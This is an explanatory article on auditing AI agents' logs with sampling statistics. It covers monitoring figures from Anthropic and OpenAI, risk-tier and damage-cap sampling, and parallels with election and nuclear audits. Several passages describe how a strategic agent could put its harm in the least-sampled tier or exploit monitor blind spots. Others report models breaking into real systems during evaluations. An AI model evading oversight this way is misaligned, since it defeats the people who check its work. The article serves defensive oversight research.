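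None of these figures bounds the number of harmful runs that Anthropic missed, because the company did not report a random sample of unflagged internal traffic. The closest evidence in the report is a manual check of the systems that scored the model's training and behavioural tests. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of which they chose at random or by other methods that did not depend on the scores, and did not see many important misses. This check gives no upper bound without the number of random transcripts, and even 100 with no misses would have been consistent with a rate of 3%.

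Anthropic does not rely on catching every harmful run. It argues that a model that attacked once would probably attack again, and that one detection would start an investigation. If a model decides independently at each of many opportunities whether to attack, the chance that it attacks exactly once is at most about 37%. A pipeline that catches 58% of attempts, as in the running example, has an 82% chance of catching at least one of two. This argument is reasonable for scattered misbehaviour, but it fails for any kind of harm that the pipeline always misses, because repeated attempts do not make detection more likely.

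The figures also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that in August 2026 the company extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its frontier models, and the April tests provide little evidence about that traffic. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out a stricter way to test a rule for sending an agent's work to human review. An organisation chooses the rule using one set of cases, freezes it, and then tests it on cases it has not used before.

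In a test of AI systems that audit medical records, two systems had almost the same accuracy on their own, 72.8% and 72.5%, but people had to review 39.2% of the first system's cases and only 29.6% of the second's to bring accuracy to 76%. How much human review achieves depends on whether the right cases reach the reviewers, so a company that changes the filters that choose cases for review should repeat the test.

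### OpenAI's published figures

In March 2026, OpenAI described a similar system for its internal coding agents. IT Brief UK reported that the system had monitored tens of millions of runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which staff reviewed. Many of these conversations came from OpenAI's own tests. No real conversation triggered the highest-severity alert, which is meant for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

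The absence of top-level alerts is informative only if the monitor can detect the behaviour that should trigger them. If it flags each run containing such behaviour independently with probability *s*, its sensitivity, the chance that it flags none of *H* such runs is (1 − *s*)ᴴ. With a sensitivity of 50%, seeing no alerts rules out five or more such runs at 95% confidence. With a sensitivity of 1%, it rules out 299 or more. Even the bound at 1% sensitivity would be tighter than the one the elusion test gave for the million runs, because the monitor scans nearly all the logs while the reviewers read 3,000.

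However, the calculation assumes that every harmful run has the same independent chance of triggering an alert. If the monitor never detects some kind of scheming, any number of such runs could occur without an alert. An elusion test can check for this, because human reviewers may notice things that the monitor misses. But reviewers can have blind spots too, and in the research-sabotage experiment described earlier, human auditors did only slightly better than chance.

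OpenAI also stated that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. This tests the monitor's sensitivity on real cases, but only for misbehaviour that employees notice. If employees had reported 30 interactions, for example, catching all 30 would put the monitor's sensitivity to such misbehaviour above 90%. Obvious cases are easy for both employees and the monitor to catch, so the result probably overstates the monitor's sensitivity to harm that employees overlook.

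Outsiders can learn even less about missed harm from the 1,000 moderate alerts. OpenAI's tests inflate that count, and it would be lower if the monitor missed more.

### What GovAI asks companies to publish

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, concludes that outsiders cannot judge how well either company's monitoring works. In *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, GovAI objects that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how often those attacks reach human review. It also objects that matching employee reports means little if employees catch only obvious cases. The first objection is slightly too strong for Anthropic's April report, which followed five transcripts through the second filter, but five transcripts are too few to answer it.

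GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, and the share of those that reviewers escalate. Multiplying the three figures gives the whole pipeline's sensitivity to such attacks. In the running example, 72% of harmful runs reach a reviewer and reviewers recognise 80% of those, so overall sensitivity is about 58%. If the monitor covered only 95% of runs, it would fall to about 55%.

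The organisation also wants companies to report the time between an attack and its detection. Anthropic took roughly three months to notice one incident. In a letter about it, Rep. Casar's office pointed out that Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The office argued that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

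GovAI's final recommendation is that synthetic attacks should resemble those a real misaligned model might make, because the detection figures are informative only if the attacks are realistic.

These recommendations would improve on current practice, but they do not include an elusion test, in which reviewers read a random sample of unflagged runs. Outsiders could use the published figures to work out how well a pipeline detects synthetic attacks, but they would have no check on other kinds of real harm. An elusion test would not require new technology. Reviewers would need time to read the runs, and the company would have to publish how many they read, how many they found harmful, and how well they did on planted cases.

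Outside evaluators could verify some of this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that they examine which flags reach reviewers, how quickly staff respond, and how staff handled earlier flags. Such work can be expensive. When METR and Redwood Research investigated an OpenAI security incident, their AI-assisted analysis of about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries cost roughly $400,000. They had planned two days on site but spent six.

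### Whether planted cases resemble real harm

Every correction based on planted cases assumes that reviewers and monitors recognise real harm about as often as they recognise planted harm. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) found that the measured miss rate of a monitor OpenAI formerly used ranged from under 1% to 23%, depending on how they made the test cases. At those rates, the number of harmful runs left unflagged in the running example would range from at most two to 46 out of 200.

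Unlike real harm, planted cases usually come from a process that would not occur in the agent's normal work, they take place in test environments, and they depict harms that somebody thought to specify. Griffin and colleagues point out that traces of how a planted transcript was made can make it easier or harder to flag than a real one, so it is not obvious in advance whether the detection rate on planted cases will overstate or understate the rate on real harm.

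A developer can test a monitor on deliberately difficult cases and treat the result as a worst case. Griffin and colleagues argue that if the monitor does badly on very hard cases, the developer can dismiss them as unrealistic, and if the cases are milder, nobody can be sure that they are harder than real attacks. They say companies need to explain why their test cases are informative about real use, but that how to do this convincingly is an open problem.

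Another response is to make the transcripts more realistic. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which ran a different kind of experiment, used 500 synthetic transcripts of serious misbehaviour, such as stealing model weights or sabotaging research. One language model wrote the transcripts and revised them until another judged that they looked real. This removes obvious signs of fabrication and adds details such as errors and recoveries. But a transcript can look real and still show something no real agent would do, or leave out what real agents do most often.

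Test cases that are easy to produce may be especially poor substitutes for real ones. Yang and colleagues trained a small model as a monitor on about 154,000 examples of misbehaviour and normal behaviour. They chose the misbehaviour partly because it was easy to construct. The model improved mainly at detecting similar misbehaviour and did not reliably get better at detecting new kinds. The experiment was about training, but a test built from the same kinds of cases would have missed this weakness.

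Real incidents are realistic test cases, but there are few of them. When Anthropic replayed three of its cybersecurity incidents to the classifier that blocks dangerous actions in its coding product, the classifier would have stopped two. At 95% confidence, its sensitivity could still be as low as 14%. Companies can add each new incident to the planted cases, as long as they keep it out of the material they use to improve the monitor. Otherwise the monitor may just learn to recognise that incident.

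A company can also publish a separate bound for each kind of harm instead of averaging over kinds that differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose reviewers recognise 95% of planted data deletions but only 20% of planted research sabotage, and the company plants equal numbers of each. Their average sensitivity is 57.5%, which would put the bound from 3,000 clean runs at about 0.17%. If all the real harm were sabotage, the correct bound would be 0.5%. With separate bounds of 0.105% for deletions and 0.5% for sabotage, the company would not have to guess which is more common. Neither bound covers kinds of harm that the company didn't think to plant.

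## Sampling by risk tier when harm does not respond to the tiers

A company usually knows something about which runs are dangerous. For example, an agent that can change live servers could do more damage than one that summarises meetings. Auditors use this knowledge to divide records into tiers, each with its own sampling rate, and read a larger share of the records in riskier tiers.

Sampling by risk tier works best when harm is concentrated where the company expects it and stays there. Ordinary mistakes stay there, because an agent that misreads its instructions doesn't choose the tier where that happens. A strategic agent, which considers the review plan when deciding where to cause harm, could move its harmful actions to the tier with the lightest review.

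### A plan with three tiers

Suppose the company sorts its 1,000,000 runs into three tiers, based on each agent's permissions and a monitor's suspicion score. It reads every high-risk run, 10% of the medium-risk runs and 1% of the low-risk runs. As before, 200 runs are harmful, and for now reviewers recognise every harmful run they read.

| Tier | Runs | Sampling rate | Reviews | Harmful runs | Harmful runs found, on average |
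|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 100% | 10,000 | 140 (70%) | 140 |
| Medium | 90,000 | 10% | 9,000 | 40 (20%) | 4 |
| Low | 900,000 | 1% | 9,000 | 20 (10%) | 0.2 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 28,000 | 200 | about 144 |

The plan catches about 72% of the harm. A uniform sample of 28,000 runs would catch 2.8%, or five or six harmful runs. Nearly all of the gain comes from the high tier, which has 1% of the runs and 70% of the harm.

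A team that can read only 3,000 logs would have to cut these rates to about a ninth. It would then catch about 7.7% of the harm, compared with 0.3% from a uniform sample of the same size. If it used all 3,000 reviews on the high tier, it would catch 21% but learn nothing about the other 990,000 runs.

If the tiers are unrelated to harm, the plan catches the same share of harmful runs on average as uniform sampling would. The 200 harmful runs would be spread in proportion to the size of each tier, with 2 in the high tier, 18 in the medium and 180 in the low. The team would find 2, 1.8 and 1.8 of them on average, for a total of 5.6, which is again 2.8%.

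### Weighting each run by one over its sampling rate

Suppose the team finds 140 harmful runs in the high tier, four in the medium tier and none in the low tier. Dividing 144 by 28,000 reviews gives a harm rate of 0.51%, about 26 times the true rate of 0.02%, because the team reviewed a far larger share of the riskier runs.

To correct for this, the team counts each harmful run it finds as one divided by that run's sampling rate:

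estimated number of harmful runs = sum of (1 ÷ sampling rate) over the harmful runs found

A harmful run from the high tier counts as 1, one from the medium tier as 10 and one from the low tier as 100, so the estimate is 140 + 40 + 0, or 180. Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Over many draws it averages out to the true number, even if the company chose its tiers badly, because each harmful run adds 1 on average. A harmful run in the low tier, for example, has a 1% chance of adding 100 and a 99% chance of adding nothing.

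A single estimate can still be far from the true count. If the team had drawn one of the 20 harmful runs in the low tier, the estimate would have been 280. Each harmful run in a tier with sampling rate *f* adds (1 − *f*)/*f* to the variance of the estimate. This is 0 in the high tier, 9 in the medium tier and 99 in the low tier. The total variance is 40 × 9 + 20 × 99, or 2,340, so the standard deviation is about 48 runs. With a uniform sample of 28,000 runs, it would be about 83.

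The tiered plan therefore finds 26 times as much harm as uniform sampling, but its estimate of the total is less than twice as precise. If the tiers were unrelated to harm, the estimate's standard deviation would rise to about 134, which is higher than under uniform sampling. The low tier's 1% sampling rate weakens an upper bound even more, because the bound has to hold even if all the undetected harm is in that tier.

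The weights are valid only if every run had a known chance of selection above zero. If the company never samples some group of runs, the estimate covers only the rest. The company also has to assign tiers before reviewers read any runs. If a reviewer found a harmful run in the low tier and moved it to the high tier, its weight would fall from 100 to 1, and the estimate would be far too low.

The estimate needs a separate correction for reviewers' mistakes, as it does with a uniform sample. If reviewers recognise 80% of the harmful runs they review, each one they find in the low tier should count as 125 instead of 100. Their sensitivity may differ between tiers, for example if harm in the low tier is subtler, so the company should plant test cases in each tier.

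### Dividing the reviews between tiers

The best way to divide a fixed number of reviews depends on what the company wants from them. For the most precise estimate of the total, the standard rule is Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman set out in 1934. The number of reviews in each tier should be proportional to

number of runs in the tier × standard deviation within the tier

If a share *p* of a tier's runs is harmful, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is close to √*p* when harm is rare. The sampling rate should therefore rise with the square root of the harm rate. In the example, the harm rate is 630 times higher in the high tier than in the low tier, but Neyman allocation makes the sampling rate only about 25 times higher.

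| Plan for 28,000 reviews | High tier | Medium tier | Low tier | Harm caught | Standard deviation of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 83 |
| Three-tier plan | 100% | 10% | 1% | 72% | 48 |
| Neyman allocation | 45% | 8.1% | 1.8% | 33% | 41 |
| Riskiest runs first | 100% | 20% | 0% | 74% | No valid estimate |

Neyman allocation assigns about 16,200 reviews to the low tier, where reviewers will probably find nothing. This lowers the standard deviation from 48 to 41 but cuts the share of harm caught by more than half. A company that can still undo damage or stop an agent would be foolish to make that trade.

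A company that cares only about catching harm should read the riskiest runs first, but this improves on the three-tier plan by only two percentage points. Using 9,000 reviews on the low tier means missing about four more harmful runs on average, but it seems well worth doing because it gives the company evidence about 90% of its log.

Neyman allocation also requires the harm rates that the company is trying to estimate. If last month's reviewers found no harm in the low tier and the company enters a rate of zero, the formula assigns no reviews there, and the company will never find out if it was wrong. Setting a minimum sampling rate for every tier prevents this. When logs in some tiers take longer to read, the formula also divides each tier's share by the square root of the time per review, so a tier whose logs take four times as long gets half as many reviews as it otherwise would.

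### Sampling in proportion to size

Where harm can be measured as an amount, such as a sum of money, the company can make each run's chance of selection proportional to the amount involved instead of using tiers.

Suppose the agents paid out $50 million in refunds. If reviewers sample refunds in proportion to their size, a $5,000 refund is 100 times as likely to be drawn as a $50 one. This is the same as picking dollars at random and checking the refund each belongs to. If 299 such draws all lead to correct refunds, the company can say with 95% confidence that it paid out less than $500,000, or 1% of the money, by mistake.

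A uniform sample of runs would be much weaker evidence about how much money was wrongly paid out. If ten runs had each wrongly paid out $1 million, the company would have lost 20% of the total, but a uniform sample of 299 runs would have only a 0.3% chance of including any of them.

This method needs a recorded size for each action that limits the possible loss. It fails if an agent can record a $5,000 refund as $0, because the draw will never select it. It also works poorly for harms such as leaked passwords, where the damage has no natural maximum and nobody records its size in advance.

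### Letting an AI system's predictions guide the audit

A company may also have an AI system that predicts which records are wrong. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) shows how auditors can use such predictions without having to trust them. Each transaction has a recorded value, and an unknown fraction of that value, between 0 and 1, is misstated. The auditor estimates the misstated share of the total value to within a chosen margin and at a chosen confidence, using as few manual checks as possible. This differs from a risk-limiting election audit, which tests an announced result.

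An auditor who needed complete certainty would check transactions from the largest down and stop when the rest totaled less than the margin. If the auditor accepts a small risk of error, they can draw transactions at random and stop much earlier.

The AI system might predict errors well in past clients' books but badly in a new client's. One method that Shekhar and colleagues propose therefore uses the predictions only to choose what people check. Transactions with a high value and a high predicted error get a higher chance of selection, and the auditor divides each result by that transaction's chance of selection. Bad predictions waste checks and widen the interval, but they do not bias the estimate or break the guarantee.

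The guarantee comes from a series of imaginary bets. For every possible value of the misstated share, the auditor opens an account with $1 and bets against that value. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and by a theorem called Ville's inequality the account has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The auditor rules out every value whose account reaches $20, and the remaining values form a 95% interval. Because the 5% limit applies to the whole series of bets, the auditor can look at the interval after every check and stop whenever it is narrow enough.

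Suppose the team audits a log with a uniform sample, wants to rule out a harm rate of 0.1%, and bets as much as it can on each run being harmless. Each clean run multiplies the account by 1/0.999, so it grows from $1 to $20 after 2,995 clean runs, the same number that the clean-sample formula gives. But a single harmful run would empty the account and leave the team with nothing to bet on later runs.

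If the team stakes 80% of the maximum instead, it needs about 3,740 clean runs when it finds no harm. One harmful run cuts the account to a fifth, and the team then needs about 5,750 clean runs in all. A fixed plan that allows one finding needs about 4,740 runs. A team that can stop at any point therefore reads about a fifth more runs than under the fixed plan if it finds one harmful run, and about a fifth fewer if it finds none.

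When auditors do not know how good the predictions are, Shekhar and colleagues recommend using them as a control variate. Auditors have predictions for all the transactions, so they can calculate how far the sample's average prediction differs from the overall average and correct the estimate for the error this difference implies. They use the checks to estimate how closely predictions and real errors agree, and if the two are unrelated, the correction shrinks toward zero.

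For agent logs, a monitor's suspicion score could serve as the prediction. The main danger is a harmful run with a very low score. If such a run has a 0.01% chance of selection, it counts as 10,000 harmful runs if the team draws it, and the interval has to stay wide to allow for that possibility. A minimum sampling rate limits the problem, as it does with tiers.

### Evidence from ordinary errors

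Recent experiments suggest that targeted review finds more ordinary errors than random review. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of choosing which AI answers people should check. It used 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately made wrong. With a budget of 144 checks, or 20% of the answers, random review left 80% of the wrong answers unread. Ranking the answers by estimated risk left 60.5% unread, close to the minimum of 60%, since 144 checks can cover at most 40% of the 360 wrong answers.

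These results are for single answers, half of which were wrong, so even perfect ranking could only double the number of errors that random review found. If 200 runs in a million are harmful, good ranking could help far more, but false alarms could also make up most of the review queue.

Park and colleagues also tried ranking answers by how serious an error would be and how easily a reviewer could correct it. Reviewers then read about the same number of wrong answers, but the number that could be corrected from the available evidence rose from roughly 43 to 102. Similarly, a company could first review runs whose damage is still reversible. Under the new ranking, however, reviewers read none of the 60 answers that overstated the scope of a claim. Reviewing a small random sample of the rest would give them at least some chance of finding such errors.

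*Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) tests targeted review on the actions of AI agents. A small, openly available model reads the same context as the agent and gives the proposed action a confidence score, based on the probabilities the model assigns to words. When people take over the half of the actions with the lowest scores, the accuracy of the other half is 5 to 30 percentage points higher than the accuracy of all the actions.

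On difficult coding tasks, a large open model replaced the small one and reached an AUROC of 0.825, while the agent's own stated confidence reached 0.598, not much better than guessing. The method failed on a benchmark where most errors were omissions, perhaps because an action the agent never took leaves nothing to score. With a million runs, half of all actions is also far more than a team could review, so the size of the gain may not carry over to lower review rates, though the ranking could still be useful for setting tiers.

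### Anthropic's sampling rates

Anthropic samples different kinds of internal traffic at different rates. In its April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, it gave the following rates for its two monitors, which cover most internal users.

| Traffic | What the monitor reads | Share it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning from the most common agent software | Output only | All |
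| Other outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Exchanges in which the most common agent software takes an action | Instructions, earlier steps and output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Instructions, earlier steps and output | 0.2% |
| All traffic, as an additional sample | Instructions, earlier steps and output | 0.02% |
| Anything the output-only monitor flags | Instructions, earlier steps and output | All |

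These rates apply to single exchanges with the model, and a run usually contains many. A run with 30 exchanges is almost certain to have at least one sampled at a 25% rate, but has only about a 6% chance at 0.2%. One sampled exchange can reveal a lot because the monitor also sees the earlier steps, but harm is harder to spot in long logs. The monitor flagged 87% of the difficult MonitorBench cases on their own, 63% when a long harmless passage came before the harm, and 32% when another came after it as well. Anthropic notes that the last test is less like its real setup, in which the monitor reads a long transcript many times.

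Anthropic uses these samples to catch dangerous actions, but the sampling rates could also be used to estimate how common such actions are. A harmful exchange from traffic that the monitor samples at 0.2% would count as about 500, and one that only the 0.02% sample could have picked would count as 5,000. Where two samples overlap, the company would have to combine their rates. An exchange with signs of tool use can be picked by either the 0.2% or the 0.02% sample, so its overall rate is about 0.22% and it would count as about 455.

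People read only about 50 runs a week, which a second filter selects as the most concerning. If Anthropic's staff also read 50 randomly chosen runs a week, they would cover 2,600 in a year. If they found no harmful runs and missed none, they could bound the share of harmful runs at about 0.12%. That would be loose for a company with so much traffic, but it would cover harm that both monitors miss.

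The rates had hardly changed by the August 2026 Risk Report, which covers events up to mid-July. According to passages thezvi quotes, a newer Claude model had become the second monitor, and the 0.02% sample was "not consistent". According to ai.rud.is, the second monitor read roughly half of the text from agent software at some point.

Inconsistent sampling, or leaving some traffic unmonitored, is a bigger problem for an estimate than a low sampling rate. Anthropic can correct for a sampling rate of 0.02% by weighting, but not for a rate that is unknown or zero. thezvi suggests giving every output, however harmless it looks, a small random chance of being monitored, to avoid predictable blind spots. This would also let Anthropic estimate harm across all its traffic.

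When Anthropic announced the August extension of its monitoring, it did not give sampling rates for the added traffic. It also acknowledged that its earlier work had missed evaluations, especially those that outside partners ran. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it had generally only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

### How Anthropic found the 2026 incidents

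Claude models broke into real systems during such evaluations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI disclosed its own incident on July 21. Anthropic began its review on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day. The next day it found three incidents, the earliest from April. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed anything, and Anthropic had not yet been able to reach the third.

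Anthropic found the three incidents within about a day of looking, so the delay was mainly because nobody had searched those logs properly. Random sampling by people would probably not have found them much sooner. The first review covered 141,006 runs, six of which were part of the incidents. A team reading 3,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 12% chance of drawing at least one of the six, and would have had to read about 55,400 for a 95% chance.

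In late July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a similar problem at a much higher rate. According to ai.rud.is, it ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, and in ten of the runs a model acted against real targets on the internet. A random sample of 30 runs would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten. The institute reported the incident on August 4, about a week after the tests.

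Risk tiers could have helped Anthropic if it had put these runs in the high tier. It had good reason to review them closely, because it had reduced the models' safeguards and set them to attack computer systems. But it believed that the test environments had no internet access, and it acknowledges that an evaluation with only fictional targets can appear low-risk. The runs were dangerous because of a misconfiguration that nobody knew about, so a tier based on the intended setup would have missed them. Anthropic says that such environments increasingly need the same security as its other systems.

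A safer rule would assign tiers by what happened in a run, such as whether the agent contacted a public web address. Anthropic did something similar in the wider search it began after finding the fourth incident. Claude read only the transcripts that showed signs of internet access, which were 9.2 million of about 481 million, or about 2%.

The search had, in effect, two tiers. Claude read one in full and did not read the other, which held about 472 million transcripts. This is a sensible way to look for break-ins over the internet, which nearly always leave a public address in the log. However, it would miss a break-in if the log did not record the address, and it gives no estimate of other kinds of harm among the 472 million unread transcripts.

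Anthropic used to rely only on sampling these evaluations afterwards. It has now added a classifier that checks actions in real time for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks any action it flags, ends the task and alerts a person.

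## Sampling by risk tier when the agent knows the tiers

The three-tier plan, in which reviewers read 100%, 10% and 1% of the runs in the high, medium and low tiers, works well when most of the harm is in the high tier. But an agent that knows the rates can do all its harm in the low tier. If all 200 harmful runs were there, reviewers would find two of them on average and would have a 13% chance of finding none. With a uniform sample of 28,000 runs, the chance of finding none would be 0.3%.

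A company should assume that a capable agent can learn the sampling rates. Anthropic has published many of its own, and an agent working inside a company may find the review policy or the code that implements it. The audit can still give a valid bound as long as the agent cannot predict which runs the reviewers will read.

### The worst placement of harm

Suppose the company generates the random seed only after sealing the logs and the list of tiers. By then the agent has already decided where to cause harm. It may have known every sampling rate, but it could not have known which runs would be sampled. So for any placement of harmful runs, the chance that the sample misses them all depends only on the rates.

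A harmful run in a tier with sampling rate *f* escapes the draw with probability 1 − *f*. If there are *m* harmful runs in the medium tier, *k* in the low tier and none in the high tier, the chance that all of them escape is at most

0.9^*m* × 0.99^*k*

A clean audit rules out every placement for which this chance is below the 5% risk limit. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum, to which each harmful run contributes −ln(1 − *f*). A clean audit therefore cannot rule out any placement whose sum is at most ln(1/0.05), or about 3.00.

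| Tier or plan | Sampling rate | Contribution of each harmful run | Most harmful runs a clean audit leaves possible there |
|---|---|---|---|
| High tier | 100% | Unlimited | 0 |
| Medium tier | 10% | 0.105 | 28 |
| Low tier | 1% | 0.01005 | 298 |
| Uniform sample of 28,000 | 2.8% | 0.0284 | 105 |

These figures, like the others for the example company, are calculations and not results from a real audit.

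The agent can also mix tiers. A placement with 14 harmful runs in the medium tier and 150 in the low tier adds up to 2.98, so a clean audit would not rule it out. Another 20 in the low tier would raise the total to 3.18, and a clean audit would then rule it out. But the agent can fit in the largest number of harmful runs by putting them all in the low tier, where each adds the least to the total. The least-sampled tier therefore sets the bound on the number of harmful runs. That bound is 298 for the tiered plan, compared with 105 for a uniform sample that takes the same review effort.

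Most of the tiered plan's reviews do nothing to lower that bound. Reviewing 1% of every tier would take only 10,000 reviews and give the same bound of 298 harmful runs. The tiered plan's other 18,000 reviews mainly help catch ordinary mistakes.

Choosing a placement at random doesn't help the agent. Every placement with more than 298 harmful runs has less than a 5% chance of producing a clean audit, so a random choice among them does too. The bound would fail if the agent learned before acting which runs would be sampled, or if someone moved runs between tiers after seeing which ones the reviewers would read.

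Only harmful runs found in the other two tiers affect the limit, because reviewers read the whole high tier and, in this calculation, recognise all the harm in it. If the team finds one harmful run among the 18,000 it reads in the other two tiers, those tiers could contain up to 472 harmful runs, including the one it found.

### How election auditors handle unknown splits of error

Election officials also have to combine samples from groups of ballots without knowing which group contains the errors. In Colorado, counties with older equipment and about 2% of the voters could run only ballot-polling audits, while the rest could run comparison audits. *Risk-Limiting Audits by Stratified Union-Intersection Tests of Elections (SUITE)* (Ottoboni, Stark and colleagues, 2018) proposes a way to combine the two types of audit that considers every possible split of the error between the two groups of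 counties.

In the earlier example of a 30,000-vote lead, the outcome is wrong if errors overstated the lead by at least that much. All of the error might be in one group, or 20,000 votes' worth might be in one and 10,000 in the other. For each split, auditors test whether each group's errors reach its share. Each test gives a P-value, which is the chance of a sample at least this favourable to the reported outcome if the errors do reach that share. Fisher's combining function, a standard formula, merges the two P-values into one. The auditors stop only if the largest combined P-value across all possible splits is below the risk limit.

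Election auditors can ignore from the start some ways of splitting the total error between groups of ballots, because a small group can contain only so much error. Similarly, a tier of 10,000 runs cannot contain more than 10,000 harmful ones.

In one of the paper's examples, voters cast 110,000 ballots, 9.1% of them in counties without usable ballot records, and the winner's margin was 1.8%. A sample of 1,200 ballots confirmed a correct result at a 10% risk limit in 94% of 10,000 simulations. A comparison audit of every county would have needed 263 ballots if it found no errors, but the older equipment made that impossible. A polling audit of every county would have needed about 14,000. In another example, the reported winner led by just over 1%, but the candidates had actually tied. After 1,500 ballots, the largest combined P-value was above 25%, so the audit could not stop.

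SUITE works with almost any test in each group, but this flexibility loosens the bound when both samples are clean. For the medium and low tiers of the log audit, Fisher's function would give an upper bound of 472 harmful runs instead of 298. The company can use the bound of 298 because it knows the exact chance that both samples are clean.

A later method also avoids much of the penalty. According to *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026), Spertus, Sridhar and Stark (2024) measure the evidence in each group with a process like the betting accounts described earlier, and multiply the results. In the log audit, the company would open one account for each tier and bet against a particular placement of harm. With the largest possible bets and no findings, the product passes $20 almost exactly when the placement's evidence passes 3.00, so the limit is again 298. *Risk-Limiting Audits for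 Parliamentary Majorities* (2026) similarly multiplies evidence across parliamentary seats, and proves that the result stays valid however often auditors check it.

### Counting damage instead of runs

How much a bound of 298 harmful runs matters depends on what those runs could do. For example, Anthropic reports that its broader monitor read only 0.02% of some internal traffic. Even if that monitor recognised all harm and found none in its sample, there could still be about 15,000 harmful exchanges in that traffic. But the traffic showed no signs of tool use, which limits the direct damage an agent could do there.

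A company can limit the damage an agent does by restricting each run's permissions. A tier's damage cap is the most harm one run in that tier can do when software outside the agent enforces those permissions. For example, an agent might have read-only access to a database, or a payment system might refuse any refund above $100.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* uses two similar ideas. An agent's "effective blast radius" is the harm still possible with security controls in force. Its "maximum completed effect" is the most consequential outcome it can produce before it needs another independent decision. The maximum completed effect is closer to a damage cap for a single run, provided the agent doesn't control who or what makes that decision.

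Suppose the caps are 1 unit of damage in the low tier, 10 in the medium tier and 100 in the high tier. If a unit is $1,000, a low-risk run can cost the company at most $1,000 and a high-risk run at most $100,000. Under the tiered plan, a clean audit leaves three extreme placements to compare:

- **All in the low tier:** 298 runs at 1 unit each, or 298 units.
- **All in the medium tier:** 28 runs at 10 units each, or 280 units.
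- **All in the high tier:** none, because the team reads every run.

The agent can't do more damage by mixing harmful runs across tiers, so the worst case under the tiered plan is about 300 units. Under the uniform plan, the agent can put all 105 harmful runs in the high tier and do 10,500 units of damage. The tiered plan's bound on the number of harmful runs is almost three times as high as the uniform plan's, but its bound on damage is about 35 times lower.

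Harm is often hardest to detect when it comes from a few actions that each do a lot of damage. Stark's *Conservative statistical post-election audits* (2008) proves a similar result for audits that check whole precincts. When every precinct is equally likely to be drawn, auditors are most likely to miss error that is concentrated in as few precincts as possible. Sampling high-damage runs more heavily removes the advantage of concentrating harm in a few runs.

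### Sampling in proportion to the damage cap

To give an agent no better place to cause harm, the company can make every unit of damage equally likely to be caught in any tier. Suppose it wants to rule out a total of *D* units at a 5% risk limit. Damage of that amount has to contribute ln 20 to the evidence, wherever it takes place, so each unit has to contribute (ln 20)/*D*. A run with a damage cap of *c* must therefore contribute *c* times as much:

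−ln(1 − *f*) = *c* × (ln 20)/*D*

Solving for the sampling rate gives

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(*c*/*D*)

When *f* is small, −ln(1 − *f*) is almost equal to *f*, so the sampling rate is about 3*c*/*D*, which is proportional to the damage cap. A run that does less damage than its cap allows still contributes the full amount of evidence, as long as reviewers recognise the harm.

Ruling out 300 units of damage in the example requires reading 63% of the high tier, 9.5% of the medium tier and 1% of the low tier, or about 23,800 runs in all. A uniform sample would have to include 63% of every tier, or about 632,000 runs, because three runs in the high tier could do that much damage.

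With only 3,000 reviews, the same rule gives sampling rates of about 10%, 1.1% and 0.11%. A clean audit bounds the damage at about 2,740 units, compared with 99,700 for a uniform sample of 3,000.

Unlike Neyman allocation, this rule doesn't require the company to estimate the harm rate in each tier, which a strategic agent can change as soon as the company has measured it.

Election and financial auditors use closely related rules. According to Lindeman and colleagues, efficient audits of ballot batches draw each batch with probability proportional to a bound on the error it could contain. Shekhar and colleagues find that without predictions to guide the draw, sampling transactions in proportion to their value limits how much any one transaction can affect the estimate. *GateAudit* (Panda, 2026) applies the idea to choosing the best of several AI agents without running every test. Its method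 is more likely to draw tests that could do more to change the ranking.

### Nuclear inspectors and missing uranium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants to check that no material has gone missing. Inspectors can measure only some of the containers, and someone who diverts material can choose which ones to take it from. IAEA (1982), a manual of statistical methods, gives the same formula as above, with kilograms of uranium in place of units of damage. Inspectors choose an amount they want to detect and an acceptable chance of missing it, then set the sampling rate in each group of containers according to the average amount of material per container.

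One example is a uranium fuel plant with seven groups of containers, 67,730 in all. The inspectors want at least a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 1,500 kilograms. In one group of 12,000 containers holding 20 kilograms each, they sample 470, or 3.9%. In another group of 47,760 containers holding 5 kilograms each, they sample 475, or 1%. Containers that hold four times as much material get about four times the sampling rate. Across all seven groups, inspectors check 994 containers.

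The manual then works through three ways a diverter could take 1,500 kilograms from several groups. In one, the diverter takes 400 kilograms from the 20-kilogram containers, 1,000 from the 5-kilogram containers and 100 from another group. Inspectors would have a 45% chance of missing the loss in the first group and a 14% chance in the second. But the diverter has to escape detection in every group to succeed, and the chance of that is 4.9%. For the other two plans it is 4.4% and 4.3%.

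With this approach, the chance of detection depends only on the total amount falsified, not on how the diverter spreads it, which Sanborn (1981) calls a valuable property in *Some Sample-Size Considerations in Material Accountancy Verification*. The IAEA manual also calculates the sample sizes that do best against the diverter's best plan, and the results are nearly the same, such as 479 containers instead of 470.

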